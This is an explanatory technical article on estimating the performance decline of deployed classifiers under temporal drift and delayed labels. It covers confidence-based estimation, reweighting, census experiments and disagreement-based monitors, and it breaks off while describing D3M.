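# Estimating the decline of deployed models without full labels, and using the estimates to trigger retraining

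## Temporal drift, late labels and the choice to retrain

A deployed model is a machine-learning model in use. After training on past examples with known answers, it makes predictions about new cases, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent or whether an applicant will repay a loan. Many deployed models are static, meaning they do not change between one training and the next. Meanwhile, shoppers pick up new habits and fraudsters switch methods, so a static model's accuracy tends to fall over time. The usual remedy is retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer data.

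The direct way to check a deployed model is to compare its predictions with the correct answers, or labels, but labels for recent predictions often arrive months late, and some never arrive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's current performance with few or no labels, and to use the estimate to decide when to retrain. A good estimate would reveal a failing model early and save the computation of retraining one that still works well.

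### How the data change

Temporal drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives or in how inputs relate to correct answers. It comes in three kinds, which often occur together.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. An app that names dog breeds from photographs encounters it each winter, when snow fills the background but a beagle is still a beagle. Label shift is a change in how common each answer is. During a flu epidemic, a larger share of a clinic's patients has flu, although the illness looks the same in each patient. Concept shift is a change in which answer is correct for a given input. If a model predicts whether a house will sell for more than $400,000, a few years of rising prices can make its old rule wrong, because a house that would once have sold for less now sells for more, even though the house itself hasn't changed.

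A shift is harmful only if it lowers the deployed model's performance. The dog app, for example, may cope well with snow. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an early comparison of methods for detecting shift, warns that real data change constantly and often benignly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) built the tests in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* on this distinction, because an alarm should stay silent when the model still performs about as well as before and nobody needs to step in or retrain.

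Harmless shifts can cause many false alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, measured how much accuracy one such model lost on shifted versions of 14 datasets. If nothing has changed, the probability that accuracy on N examples falls by more than Δ by chance is at most exp(−NΔ²), which gives a threshold for separating real losses from noise. With 1,280 examples and a 5% tolerance for error, the threshold is about 4.8 percentage points, and the losses on seven of the 14 shifts stayed within it. An alarm that fired at every shift in these data would have been wrong half the time. With 320 examples the threshold would be near 10 points, so "harmless" here means only that the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

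Large samples make trivial differences statistically significant, which is a problem for tests that look only at inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a case from deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a change in the data was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to operations.

### Labels that come late, or only in part

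Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the correct answer. The same work puts it at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

Card fraud shows how unevenly labels can arrive. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on their industrial partner's. A model scores each authorised payment, and the riskiest payments become alerts. Investigators call the cardholders, but they can check only a few alerts a day. Other frauds come to light when customers dispute a charge. Any payment that nobody has disputed after a set time, about a month in their example, counts as genuine by default. The investigators' quick labels therefore cover only payments the model already rated as suspicious, so they are a poor sample for measuring its accuracy on other payments.

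Some labels never arrive. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) concerns fraud systems in which nobody verifies the payments that the model flags. Institutions commonly label those payments as fraud when they train the next model, so its training data includes the old model's false alarms.

Hospitals have a shorter wait for labels, but the labels that arrive first are unrepresentative. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) test their monitoring method on a model that predicts whether a patient in general internal medicine will die within 14 days. A death settles the label at once, but survival can be confirmed only after the full 14 days. If a hospital counted only the settled cases after one week, all of them would be deaths. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes the same problem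 in fraud detection, where fraudulent payments are identified quickly but most genuine ones are confirmed only after a fixed period.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, points out that in clinics the prediction can also change the outcome. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient who then survives, the warning is recorded as a false alarm. The review also describes a workaround for scarce labels in medical imaging, in which a language model extracts a stand-in diagnosis from each radiology report. Staff can then compare the imaging model's predictions with these diagnoses, though the extraction adds a second source of error.

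Late labels cause the worst problem for loans, because a loan that has not yet defaulted usually enters the data as a good loan, even though it may default later. Suppose that 8% of mortgages default within seven years, and that a quarter of those defaults happen in the first two. Two-year-old mortgages will then show a default rate of 2%. A drift detector, which is a statistical test for changes in inputs or errors, would raise an alarm here, although the new loans differ from the old ones only in age.

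Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, measured the effect on real mortgages. They trained classifiers on the labels available at a given date and compared the predicted default rates of the six youngest yearly groups of loans with the eventual rates. The predictions were too low, with a median error of 59–66%. They also proved that more data can make things worse, because with enough loans a drift detector flags the youngest group as different, discards the older groups and keeps the one with the least complete labels. Their remedy divides each group's observed rate by the share of defaults that should have appeared by that age. If that share is a quarter, an observed rate of 2% becomes 8%. In a replication on small-business loans and federal civil cases, this correction cut the error of the predicted rates by 73% and 91% respectively. The correction assumes that the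 pace at which loans default has not drifted.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and the arrival of its label the "blind period". In finance, the gap between suspecting a fault and confirming it can reach six months or more. A bank that finds a problem must also put any new model through quality checks and manual validation.

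### Measuring the decline when every label is known

With complete labels, a model's decline can be shown in a performance matrix, also called a drift matrix or accuracy matrix. Entry (i, j) is the score that a model trained on data up to period i gets on data from period j. For example, the entry in row 1950 and column 1960 is the score that a model trained on data up to 1950 gets on data from 1960. Diagonal entries are scores on the last training period, and entries with j greater than i are scores on later periods.

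Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, filled in such matrices for three datasets. Yearbook contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which a model classifies as male or female. The second dataset contains 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and a model predicts each review's star rating from its text. The third contains titles and abstracts from the preprint server arXiv from 2000 to 2025, and a model assigns the papers to seven subject categories. Holzinger and Colletti split Yearbook and arXiv into years and the reviews into half-years.

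For each period they trained a fresh model on everything up to and including that period, then scored it on every period in the dataset. They set aside 30% of each period's examples for testing, so that no model faced its own training examples; for periods after the cutoff they could use all the examples. Three numbers sum up each matrix:

- The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal entries.
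- The future score is the average of all entries with j greater than i.
- The decay is the gap between the two, with the sign chosen so that a positive decay is always a loss.

The table gives these numbers for some of the models. CNN-M and CNN-L are convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image. MLP-S is the smallest multilayer perceptron, a simpler network that treats the image as one long list of numbers. TX-M is a Transformer. ELECTRA is a pretrained language model, frozen except for a small final layer. Yearbook scores are accuracies. The arXiv scores are the probability that the model ranks a random paper in a subject above a random paper outside it, averaged over the seven subjects.

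| Dataset and model | In distribution (%) | Future (%) | Decay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, CNN-M | 92.3 | 78.4 | 13.9 |
| Yearbook, CNN-L | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
| Yearbook, MLP-S | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 |
| arXiv, TX-M | 97.9 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| arXiv, ELECTRA | 91.7 | 84.4 | 7.3 |

The in-distribution column is the sum of the other two. *Drift Happens* gives about 92.8% in its text for both convolutional networks, close to these sums. At one point the text gives 62.3% as the starting accuracy of MLP-S, but the results table lists that figure as the future score. A starting accuracy of 69.4% agrees with the 69.3% given elsewhere in the text.

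Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit their training period most tightly degrade fastest. The convolutional networks learn to rely on details around the eyes that clearly separate the sexes in one era but not in the next. The conclusion holds for decay, but a small decay doesn't show that a model is good. After losing almost 14 points, CNN-L is still about 17 points more accurate on future years than MLP-S. Guessing between two sexes gives 50% accuracy, so a model that starts at 69% has little to lose. The reviews show a similar pattern: the recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, decay the most but still make smaller errors on future reviews than the simple networks that ignore word order. Size also complicates the comparison, since the smallest Yearbook networks of most types decayed less than the larger ones.

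The averages also don't show when the losses happen. Models with a 1944 cutoff lost between 12 and 21 points on later portraits, depending on the model family. With a 1978 cutoff, every family scored higher on portraits from after 1978 than on those from 1978 itself, and CNN-L rose from 85.9% to 91.4%. The portraits of the late 1970s were harder for these models than later ones. An operator who retrained on a fixed schedule over the period the portraits cover would have retrained too rarely in some decades and needlessly in others.

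On arXiv, the model families that Holzinger and Colletti trained themselves all scored around 97–98% in distribution and dropped by only 2.7 to 3.4 points. Most of the frozen pretrained models did about the same; the exceptions were ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small drops to the pretrained language model that supplied the text features for every network, since its training had already covered most of the vocabulary. If the arXiv models were retrained on a schedule that suits the portraits, most of the retraining would be wasted.

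Nobody could build this table for a model in live use, because each column needs labels from its period and each row needs a separate model. On Yearbook alone, training 21 designs from five random starts at each of 104 yearly cutoffs produced nearly 11,000 models. The whole study took about 660 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, and most of the trained parts were small.

Even an operator with unlimited computing would lack the entries needed to decide whether to retrain. Suppose the deployed model dates from period i and it is now the end of period t. The benefit of retraining for the next period is the entry (t, t+1) minus the entry (i, t+1). No data exist yet for column t+1, and the operator has to train the new model before anyone can test it. If labels take d periods to arrive, the latest column with complete labels is t−d, which may be out of date. The operator therefore needs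 a substitute for the missing scores, such as a label-free estimate, which is an estimate of current performance made without correct answers for current data.

### Why a label-free estimate needs an assumption

Suppose that in two scenarios a lender's model receives the same 1,000 applications this month and returns the same predictions with the same stated confidence. In the first scenario, 900 of the predictions are correct. In the second, every applicant who repaid in the first defaults and every applicant who defaulted repays, so only 100 are correct.

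A label-free method can use only the old labelled data, the new applications and the model's outputs. These are identical in the two worlds, so the method must give the same accuracy estimate in both. An estimate of 90% is exact in World A and 80 points off in World B, while an estimate of 50% is 40 points off in both. A better calculation cannot help, because only the labels distinguish the worlds. Even if only 50 of the applicants behave differently, accuracy can change by five points without any change in the inputs.

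Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know the distributions of the old labelled data and the new inputs exactly. We can then calculate the accuracy of any classifier if and only if these distributions allow just one relation between new inputs and new labels. If two relations both fit, we can build a classifier that, wherever they disagree about an input, predicts an answer that is less likely under the first relation than under the second. Its error is higher if the first relation holds, but we cannot determine from the available data which one does. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible predictor, since both require knowing how the new labels depend on the inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets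 under Distribution Shift* (2026) contains a similar impossibility result for models that return a set of plausible answers with a guarantee that the right one is usually among them.

Without current labels, an analyst can estimate a model's accuracy by making an assumption about how the data have shifted. Under pure covariate shift, the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, so the analyst can reweight old labelled cases to match the new mix of inputs. Under pure label shift, the analyst reweights them by how common each answer has become, which can be inferred from the new inputs under mild conditions. Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions lead to different estimates from the same data, so a method that is right for one kind of shift is wrong for the other.

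At the flu clinic, suppose that 90% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 30% of other patients, and that half of all patients had flu when the developers trained the model. The model predicts flu for anyone with a fever and is right 80% of the time. The share of patients with a fever then rises from 60% to 78%. If the cause is an epidemic (label shift), 80% of patients now have flu and the model's accuracy has risen to 86%. If more patients have a fever, but patients with and without a fever are as likely to have flu as before (covariate shift), accuracy has fallen to about 78%. Temperature readings alone can't distinguish the two cases.

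Concept shift satisfies neither assumption, and Solozobov's experiment shows that label-free signals can miss it. He took a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, injected artificial drift and hid the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free signals caught covariate shift, and mixtures of different shifts, in every run. The signals missed the drift when he changed which transactions were fraudulent and left the inputs alone. This is one person's work on one dataset with artificial drift, but the miss is consistent with the theory. Fraudsters have good reason to cause this kind of drift by making stolen-card purchases look like ordinary ones.

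### Triggers, policies and the price of retraining

A retraining policy is a rule for when to retrain. The simplest is periodic retraining, which follows a fixed schedule. As a baseline, *When to Retrain* (2026) spreads a budget of 20 retrainings evenly over a stream of 10,000 steps, one every 500 steps. Such a schedule needs no tuning and noise cannot trigger it, but it retrains equally often whether or not the data are changing.

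A retraining trigger is a rule that starts retraining when a measured quantity meets a condition. The classic trigger fires when the average error over a recent window of predictions passes a threshold. If the threshold is low, noise can set off retraining and use up the budget before the drift begins, while a high threshold delays retraining until errors have accumulated. A more serious weakness is that errors can't be measured until labels arrive, so with a label delay of 90 days, the trigger responds to mistakes the model made three months ago. Other triggers need no labels. Some respond to changes in the inputs, as the policies in the *Modyn* (2023) system do, and others can use a label-free estimate of performance. According to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), production teams often rely on fixed schedules or fixed drift thresholds.

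The best choice depends on the cost of retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the full cost of retraining against the cost of an ageing model's mistakes, and stresses that the full cost goes well beyond computing. The computing ranges from minutes on one machine to long runs on many chips, and a team that retrains weekly pays for it 52 times a year.

Labelling can cost more, because somebody has to call the cardholders or read the scans. A team that retrains in a hurry will train on whatever labels exist. Yin and colleagues found with mortgage classifiers that a model fitted to recent but incomplete labels can predict default rates that are far too low when it is first deployed. For a lender, waiting can be safer even when the old model has started to decline.

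After retraining, engineers must validate the new model before it replaces the old one. Solozobov notes that in banking this validation is partly manual and delays deployment. The old model stays in service during the delay, so its errors from drift continue even after the operator has paid for retraining.

Replacing a model also carries a risk, because the new model can get cases wrong that the old one got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls these errors "negative flips". There can be many of them even when overall accuracy improves. If the old model was right 90% of the time and the new one is right 92% of the time, as many as 8 cases in every 100 may have gone from right to wrong, while 10 went from wrong to right. A customer whose card worked last week and fails today doesn't benefit from the higher overall accuracy.

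## Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence: tests on census data

Many classifiers return a probability with each answer. If a fraud model assigns a 90% probability to each of 1,000 answers and its probabilities are reliable, about 900 of those answers should be right. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) uses this idea to estimate performance without labels, and the Belgian company NannyML distributes it in an open-source monitoring library. Like every label-free estimate, it depends on an assumption, in this case that the probabilities stay reliable on current data.

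### From probabilities to an estimate

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of 500 loan applicants a 20% chance of default, about 100 of them default. A calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. If a fifth of all applicants default, a model that gives everyone a 20% chance is calibrated, but it can't distinguish good risks from bad ones. An accurate model can also be badly calibrated. If a model gives 99% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, its confidence overstates its accuracy by nine percentage points.

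CBPE therefore starts by correcting the probabilities, and then works in three steps:

1. The operator collects reference data, meaning labelled cases from outside the training set, and fits a calibrator to them. This is a small second model that learns how often the answer was positive at each raw probability. If 30% of the applicants with a raw score of 0.2 defaulted, the calibrator turns 0.2 into 0.3.
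2. For each new prediction, the calibrated probability p gives the chance that the prediction is right. The chance is p if the model predicted a positive, and 1 − p if it predicted a negative.
3. The average of these chances over a window, such as a week's predictions, is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a window contains four payments with calibrated fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model flags every payment at 0.5 or above. The first payment adds 0.9 to the expected number of true positives (correct alarms) and 0.1 to the expected number of false positives (false alarms).

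| Fraud probability | Prediction | Chance of being right | True positives | False positives | True negatives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Fraud | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Fraud | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Fraud | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Genuine | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Whole window | | 0.75 (average) | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The expected accuracy is 0.75. The counts also give other measures, which matter when one answer is rare. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent, a model that never raises an alarm is 99.8% accurate while catching no fraud. Here the expected precision, the share of alarms that are real frauds, is 2.3 out of 3, or 77%. The expected recall, the share of frauds that the model catches, is about 2.3 out of 2.6, or 88%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses the same sums to estimate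 the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number.

The raw probability determines the prediction, and the calibrated probability is used only to estimate how likely that prediction is to be correct. NannyML's *Estimating Model Performance Without Labels* gives the example of a raw score below 0.5 that calibration raises to 0.55. The model still predicts a negative, but the estimate counts that prediction as more likely wrong than right.

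A single calibrator for all classes can fail on a rare class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that confidence-based estimates generalise badly to the imbalanced datasets common in medical imaging, and fits separate calibration parameters for each class. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, also calibrates each predicted class separately.

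### What the theory guarantees

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, showed that a model's average confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimate of its accuracy if the model is calibrated on current data. For accuracy, average confidence gives the same number as CBPE. Among current predictions with confidence s, a calibrated model gets a share s right. Its accuracy is the average of these shares, weighted by the number of predictions at each confidence, which equals the average confidence. The estimate is therefore correct on average, and because its variance is at most 1/(4n) for a window of n predictions, it approaches the true accuracy as the window grows. Calibration on the reference data is not enough for either result.

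The accuracy in any one window still varies by chance. Kivimäki and colleagues treat each prediction as the toss of a coin with its own bias, so the number of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution. For the four payments above, the chance that all four predictions are right is 30%, and the chance that exactly three are right is 44%. In a window of 500 payments in the same proportions, the actual accuracy would fall between about 71% and 79% in 95% of cases. The calculation assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely, which would be false if a gang used 40 stolen cards in the same way.

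To check the intervals, Kivimäki and colleagues simulated calibrated predictions in windows of 100 to 500 and repeated each test 10,000 times. The 95% intervals contained the actual accuracy about 95% of the time. The error bands that NannyML's library used at the time were far too wide, even after the researchers narrowed them to the same nominal 95%. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification* (2025) extends the approach to any measure computed from the four confusion-matrix counts, and again gives a full probability distribution.

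With perfect calibration, the estimate would be a better guide to a model's accuracy than labels in small windows. NannyML gives the example of ten positive predictions, each with a calibrated probability of 0.6. The estimated accuracy is always 60%, but accuracy measured from labels would be 40% or lower, or 80% or higher, in a third of such windows, even though the model had not changed.

### How a new mix of inputs breaks calibration

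Pure covariate shift often breaks calibration, because people with the same score can carry different risks. In NannyML's simulated example, a lender's model uses applicants' income and sex. Among the applicants with a score of 0.2, half are women and half are men, and 4% of the women and 36% of the men default. Together they default 20% of the time, so the score is calibrated. If only women apply next month, applicants with that score will default 4% of the time. The model predicts that they will repay and is right 96% of the time, but CBPE still estimates its accuracy on them at 80%.

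The error in CBPE's estimate depends on which input changes. When NannyML's simulated applicants became richer on average, CBPE's estimate correctly rose from 69% to 76%. When the applicants became all female, the estimate stayed at 69% while the true accuracy rose to 74%. Here CBPE underestimated the model, but if only men had applied, the same flaw would have made it miss a drop in accuracy.

Kivimäki and colleagues produced a large hidden loss of accuracy in an experiment. They generated points with two features each, making some points easy to classify and others hard, and trained seven kinds of classifier on 100,000 points, 80% of them easy. They calibrated each classifier on another 25,000 points, then raised the share of hard points in stages to 60% without changing the relation between features and labels. At each stage they estimated accuracy in 1,000 windows of 500 points.

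In one scenario the true boundary between the classes was a straight line, and the estimates were good, with an average error of 1.3 points for calibrated average confidence. In the other, the label depended on a point's distance from a circle. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, could fit the circle, and their estimates stayed within about 1 point of the truth. Logistic regression can draw only a straight boundary, so it gives similar scores to easy and hard points. Its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, barely better than guessing, and the average error of its estimate reached 26.8 points. A calibrated two-way classifier is very unlikely to have 25% confidence in its own answers, so the estimate must have been too high, at about 79% throughout.

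Across all models and stages, the error of the calibrated estimate was almost perfectly correlated with the calibration error (0.98 and 0.99 in the two scenarios). Estimating accuracy this way is therefore as hard as keeping the model calibrated on unlabeled data.

### Repairing calibration with density ratios

In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) proposed a fix called probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), which fits a new calibrator for each window on reference data reweighted to resemble that window.

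The weight of a reference case is its density ratio, which is how common such cases are now divided by how common they were in the reference data. If the share of women among applicants rises from 50% to 80%, each woman in the reference data gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each man 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted default rate at a score of 0.2 is then 10.4%, which is the correct rate for the new mix. If only women apply, the weights are 2 for women and 0 for men, and the rate is 4%.

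With dozens of inputs, nobody can count shares like this, so Białek and colleagues train a classifier to tell reference cases from current ones. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a reference case a probability h of being current, its weight is h/(1 − h). A case that is equally likely to belong to either set (h = 0.5) has a weight of 1, and one that looks current (h = 0.8) has a weight of 4. A calibrator fitted with these weights then supplies the probabilities for the ordinary CBPE calculation, without any change to the deployed model.

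Białek and colleagues also proved that, for measures that average a score over individual predictions, such as accuracy, the estimate's error is at most the average calibration error on the current data. For example, if the corrected probabilities differ from the true frequencies by 3 percentage points on average, the accuracy estimate is off by at most 3 points. The guarantee does not cover F1.

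Weighting requires reference cases that resemble the current ones. If a lender starts lending to students but has none in its reference data, weighting can't estimate how often they default. Density ratios are also harder to estimate when there are many inputs or few labelled cases, and Białek and colleagues say that PAPE works best with few inputs. PAPE also takes more computation than CBPE because it trains two new models for every window, while CBPE fits its calibrator only once.

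### The census experiments

Białek and colleagues tested the method on American census data. They took five yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether a person has a job or earns a high income, for each of the 50 states. They trained five models on the 2015 data from each of the 250 resulting datasets: logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees. They used labeled data from 2016 as reference data and data from 2017 and 2018, in windows of 2,000 people, to simulate live use. After dropping cases with too little reference data or a model worse than chance, they had 959 dataset-model pairs and 36,557 windows.

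Several of the rival methods came from earlier work on image classifiers. In 2017 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a network's confidence to spot its mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, and average confidence became the standard simple estimate of accuracy. In 2021 Guillory and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the change in accuracy from the difference in average confidence between old and new data. A year later Garg and colleagues replaced the average with a threshold, chosen so that the share of old cases above it equals the accuracy on those cases. If a model was 90% accurate on the old data and 90% of its predictions there had a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 84% of its predictions on the new data exceed that threshold, its estimated accuracy there is 84%.

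Białek and colleagues also included importance weighting, which applies density ratios directly to the model's correct and incorrect predictions on the reference data. Reverse testing trains a second model to imitate the deployed model on current inputs, then scores that second model on the reference labels. Optimal transport measures how far the current probabilities are from the reference labels. The simplest baseline assumes that nothing has changed since 2016.

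The table gives each method's average error in standard errors. One standard error is the typical amount by which a score varies between random windows of 2,000 reference cases. For a model that is 80% accurate, one standard error of accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
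|---|---|---|---|
| PAPE (reweighted CBPE) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Optimal transport | 2.10 | – | – |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |

If the models' performance had been stable, assuming no change would have given an error of about 0.8 from chance alone. The actual error for accuracy was 1.62, so performance did change. PAPE's error of 0.97 and CBPE's of 1.08 are both close to the 0.8 expected from chance. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between PAPE and CBPE is about a tenth of a percentage point.

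The case for reweighting is stronger when errors are squared, which gives large misses more weight. On this measure, where lower is better, PAPE scores 1.28 for accuracy and 1.34 for F1, compared with 1.75 and 2.12 for CBPE. Assuming no change was accurate enough while a model's performance stayed within two standard errors of its 2016 level. PAPE's lead was widest in the windows where performance changed most, which are the ones that matter for deciding whether to retrain.

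Three of the four authors work at NannyML, which has an interest in the result. They also had to adapt thresholded confidence and the difference of confidences to AUROC and F1, which these methods were not designed to estimate, so the accuracy column is the fairest comparison. The census data are real, so the relation between inputs and answers may have changed between 2015 and 2018, and the errors include the effect of any such concept shift. The whole experiment took over 120 hours on one machine, or about 12 seconds per window for all the methods together, which is little compute compared with retraining a large model.

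### From an estimate to a decision

A fall in estimated accuracy doesn't by itself mean that retraining would help. In the straight-line scenario of Kivimäki and colleagues, the accuracy of one boosted-tree model fell from 91.7% to 88.6% as hard points became more common, and the estimate tracked the fall to within about a point. The accuracy of the best possible classifier also fell, from 91.7% to 88.7%. A trigger set at a two-point loss would have started retraining with almost nothing to gain. In the circular scenario, logistic regression ended 35 points below the best possible classifier, but its estimate showed no loss.

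In *Predicting temporal performance drop of deployed production spoken language understanding models* (2021), Do, Gaspers and colleagues at Amazon studied how to decide whether to update a deployed model. The model was part of a German voice assistant and worked out what a user wanted from a spoken request, such as playing a song. Engineers could update it every three weeks, but each update required computing and human labelling. The researchers fitted a linear regression to past cycles with known error rates to predict how much the error rate would change in the next cycle. Its inputs included the model's average confidence, the distance between old and new requests, and how easily a classifier could tell old requests from new ones. Once fitted, the regression needed no new labels.

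The largest test, on music requests, involved 60 decisions about whether to update the model. The rule was to keep the old model whenever the regression predicted no rise in the error rate, and a skipped update counted as right if the updated model would have been better by no more than one percentage point. The rule skipped 45 updates, and 37 of those choices (82%) were right. That is only slightly more than chance, because 46 of the 60 updates were unnecessary by this standard, so skipping 45 at random would have been right about 34 or 35 times. The regression beat chance by more under a stricter tolerance of half a point, where it skipped 22 updates and was right about 17, compared with 13 expected by chance.

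Do and colleagues scored the rule by cross-validation, so the regression could be fitted to cycles later than the one being tested. An operator would not have data from later cycles. Precision also varied by subject. In a smaller test of whether models were safe to keep, the method with the half-point tolerance did worse than random choice on requests about smart-home devices.

### The blind spot

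Each of the four payments in the earlier example can stand for 1,000 payments. Fraudsters learn to imitate purchases that the model scores at 0.3, so 60% of those payments are now fraudulent, up from 30%. The payments look the same, so the model's outputs don't change and the estimate remains 75%. But the model is now right about only 40% of the payments scored at 0.3, and its true overall accuracy has fallen to 67.5%. Reweighting can't help, because the mix of inputs is unchanged and every weight equals 1.

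Solozobov adds that concept shift usually biases the estimate upward, so it tends to make the model look better than it is when its operator most needs a warning. His second study from 2026, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, measured this blind spot on 1.37 million loans from the American platform Lending Club. He trained a logistic regression on loans from 2008 and followed it through ten yearly windows to 2018.

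He tracked four label-free signals. Two measured how far the inputs and the model's scores had moved from their 2008 distributions, and the other two measured how uncertain the predictions were and how the distribution of confidence had changed. These signals differ from CBPE, but they also use the inputs and the model's probabilities.

Solozobov then flipped the labels of some loans, from repaid to defaulted or the reverse, and left the inputs alone. He flipped 3% in 2009 and increased the share to 25% from 2013 on. In all ten windows, all four signals were identical to those without flipped labels, as the theory predicts. In another test he added noise to three inputs, once with flipped labels and once without. The signals moved by the same amount in both cases, so they could detect the change in inputs but not measure the damage from the flipped labels.

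The same experiment also shows the opposite weakness. Even without artificial drift, two of the four signals were already past their alarm thresholds in 2009, and all four were past them from 2012 on, as the mix of borrowers changed. Adding noise to the inputs changed the combined alarm score only in 2011, because in the other years it triggered no further alarms. The raw signals separated noisy data from untouched data, but only by comparison with an untouched copy of the same loans, which a bank would not have. Solozobov calls the design a stress test, since few lenders would keep a model frozen for ten years.

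To limit the risk, Kivimäki and colleagues advise relying on confidence-based estimates only where users expect no concept shift. The method is reasonable for an app that names dog breeds but poorly suited to fraud detection. The researchers also recommend monitoring the inputs for cases unlike anything in the reference data, because neither the model's confidence nor the density ratios are much use for such cases.

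Solozobov recommends regular audits, in which people label a sample of current cases. Even a small random sample can reveal an error in the estimate, and statistical methods can use the sample to correct it. He also suggests running a rival model, called a challenger, beside the deployed one. A challenger fitted to newer labels may begin to disagree with the deployed model when the correct answers change.

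When late labels for a past window arrive, the operator can check the estimator by comparing its estimate for that window with the model's actual accuracy. If the estimates were too high for several windows in a row, the calibrator is out of date and needs new reference data. But a calibrator fitted to the incomplete labels of recent loans would learn default rates that are too low, which would bias every estimate based on it.

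## Detecting harmful change from disagreement between models: a hospital mortality predictor

Confidence-based methods use a single model's probabilities, while another approach compares several models that all do well on familiar data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients under 52 to predict who will die within 14 days of admission. Two rules fit these patients equally well, one based on blood pressure and one on kidney function, because in younger patients the two usually worsen together. Many patients over 85 have had weak kidneys for years, so for them the rules often give different answers. When two rules disagree on a yes-or-no question, one is wrong. The old records can't show which, so the deployed model's good results on younger patients are no longer much evidence that it works for patients over 85.

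If all the models that fit the old data also agree about the new patients, the deployed model is probably still right, provided that the correct answers haven't changed. An operator can therefore measure disagreement without labels and treat an increase as a sign of harmful shift.

### Detectron: training models to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan based a test called Detectron on this idea in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). The test trains a new model to answer correctly on the original training data and to contradict the deployed model on a small batch of new, unlabelled cases. Answering correctly takes priority. With 50 new cases, each contradiction counts for 1/51 as much as a correct answer on a training case, so contradicting the deployed model on all 50 can't make up for one extra training error.

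Detectron then trains up to four more models to disagree with the deployed model on the cases where the earlier ones agreed with it. The disagreement rate is the share of cases in the batch where at least one of these models disagrees with the deployed one. A flexible model can disagree on some familiar cases too, so Ginsberg and colleagues run the same procedure on 100 batches of familiar data. Detectron raises an alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate is higher than the rates for 95% of the familiar batches.

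In an experiment with photographs, the deployed model was more accurate on cases where no other model disagreed with it, and its accuracy on those cases rose as the search included more models. The other models therefore tended to disagree with the deployed model where it was wrong.

Detectron must fine-tune new models for every batch it checks, and it needs the original training data each time. Ginsberg and colleagues found that about ten small training steps could be enough, so the training data are the bigger obstacle. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping old patient records with a deployed model, and a large training set may not fit on the machine that runs it.

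### How D3M works

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which Nguyen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, needs neither the training data nor any fine-tuning once the model is in use. Its key quantity is the maximum disagreement rate. Nguyen and colleagues define this as the highest rate at which any model that agrees with the deployed one on the training data can contradict it on a new batch. D3M approximates this rate in three steps:

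1. **Train.** The developers give the network a Bayesian last layer. An ordinary last layer produces one score for each possible answer, while a Bayesian one produces a bell curve of plausible scores. The model's prediction is the answer with the highest average probability across those scores.
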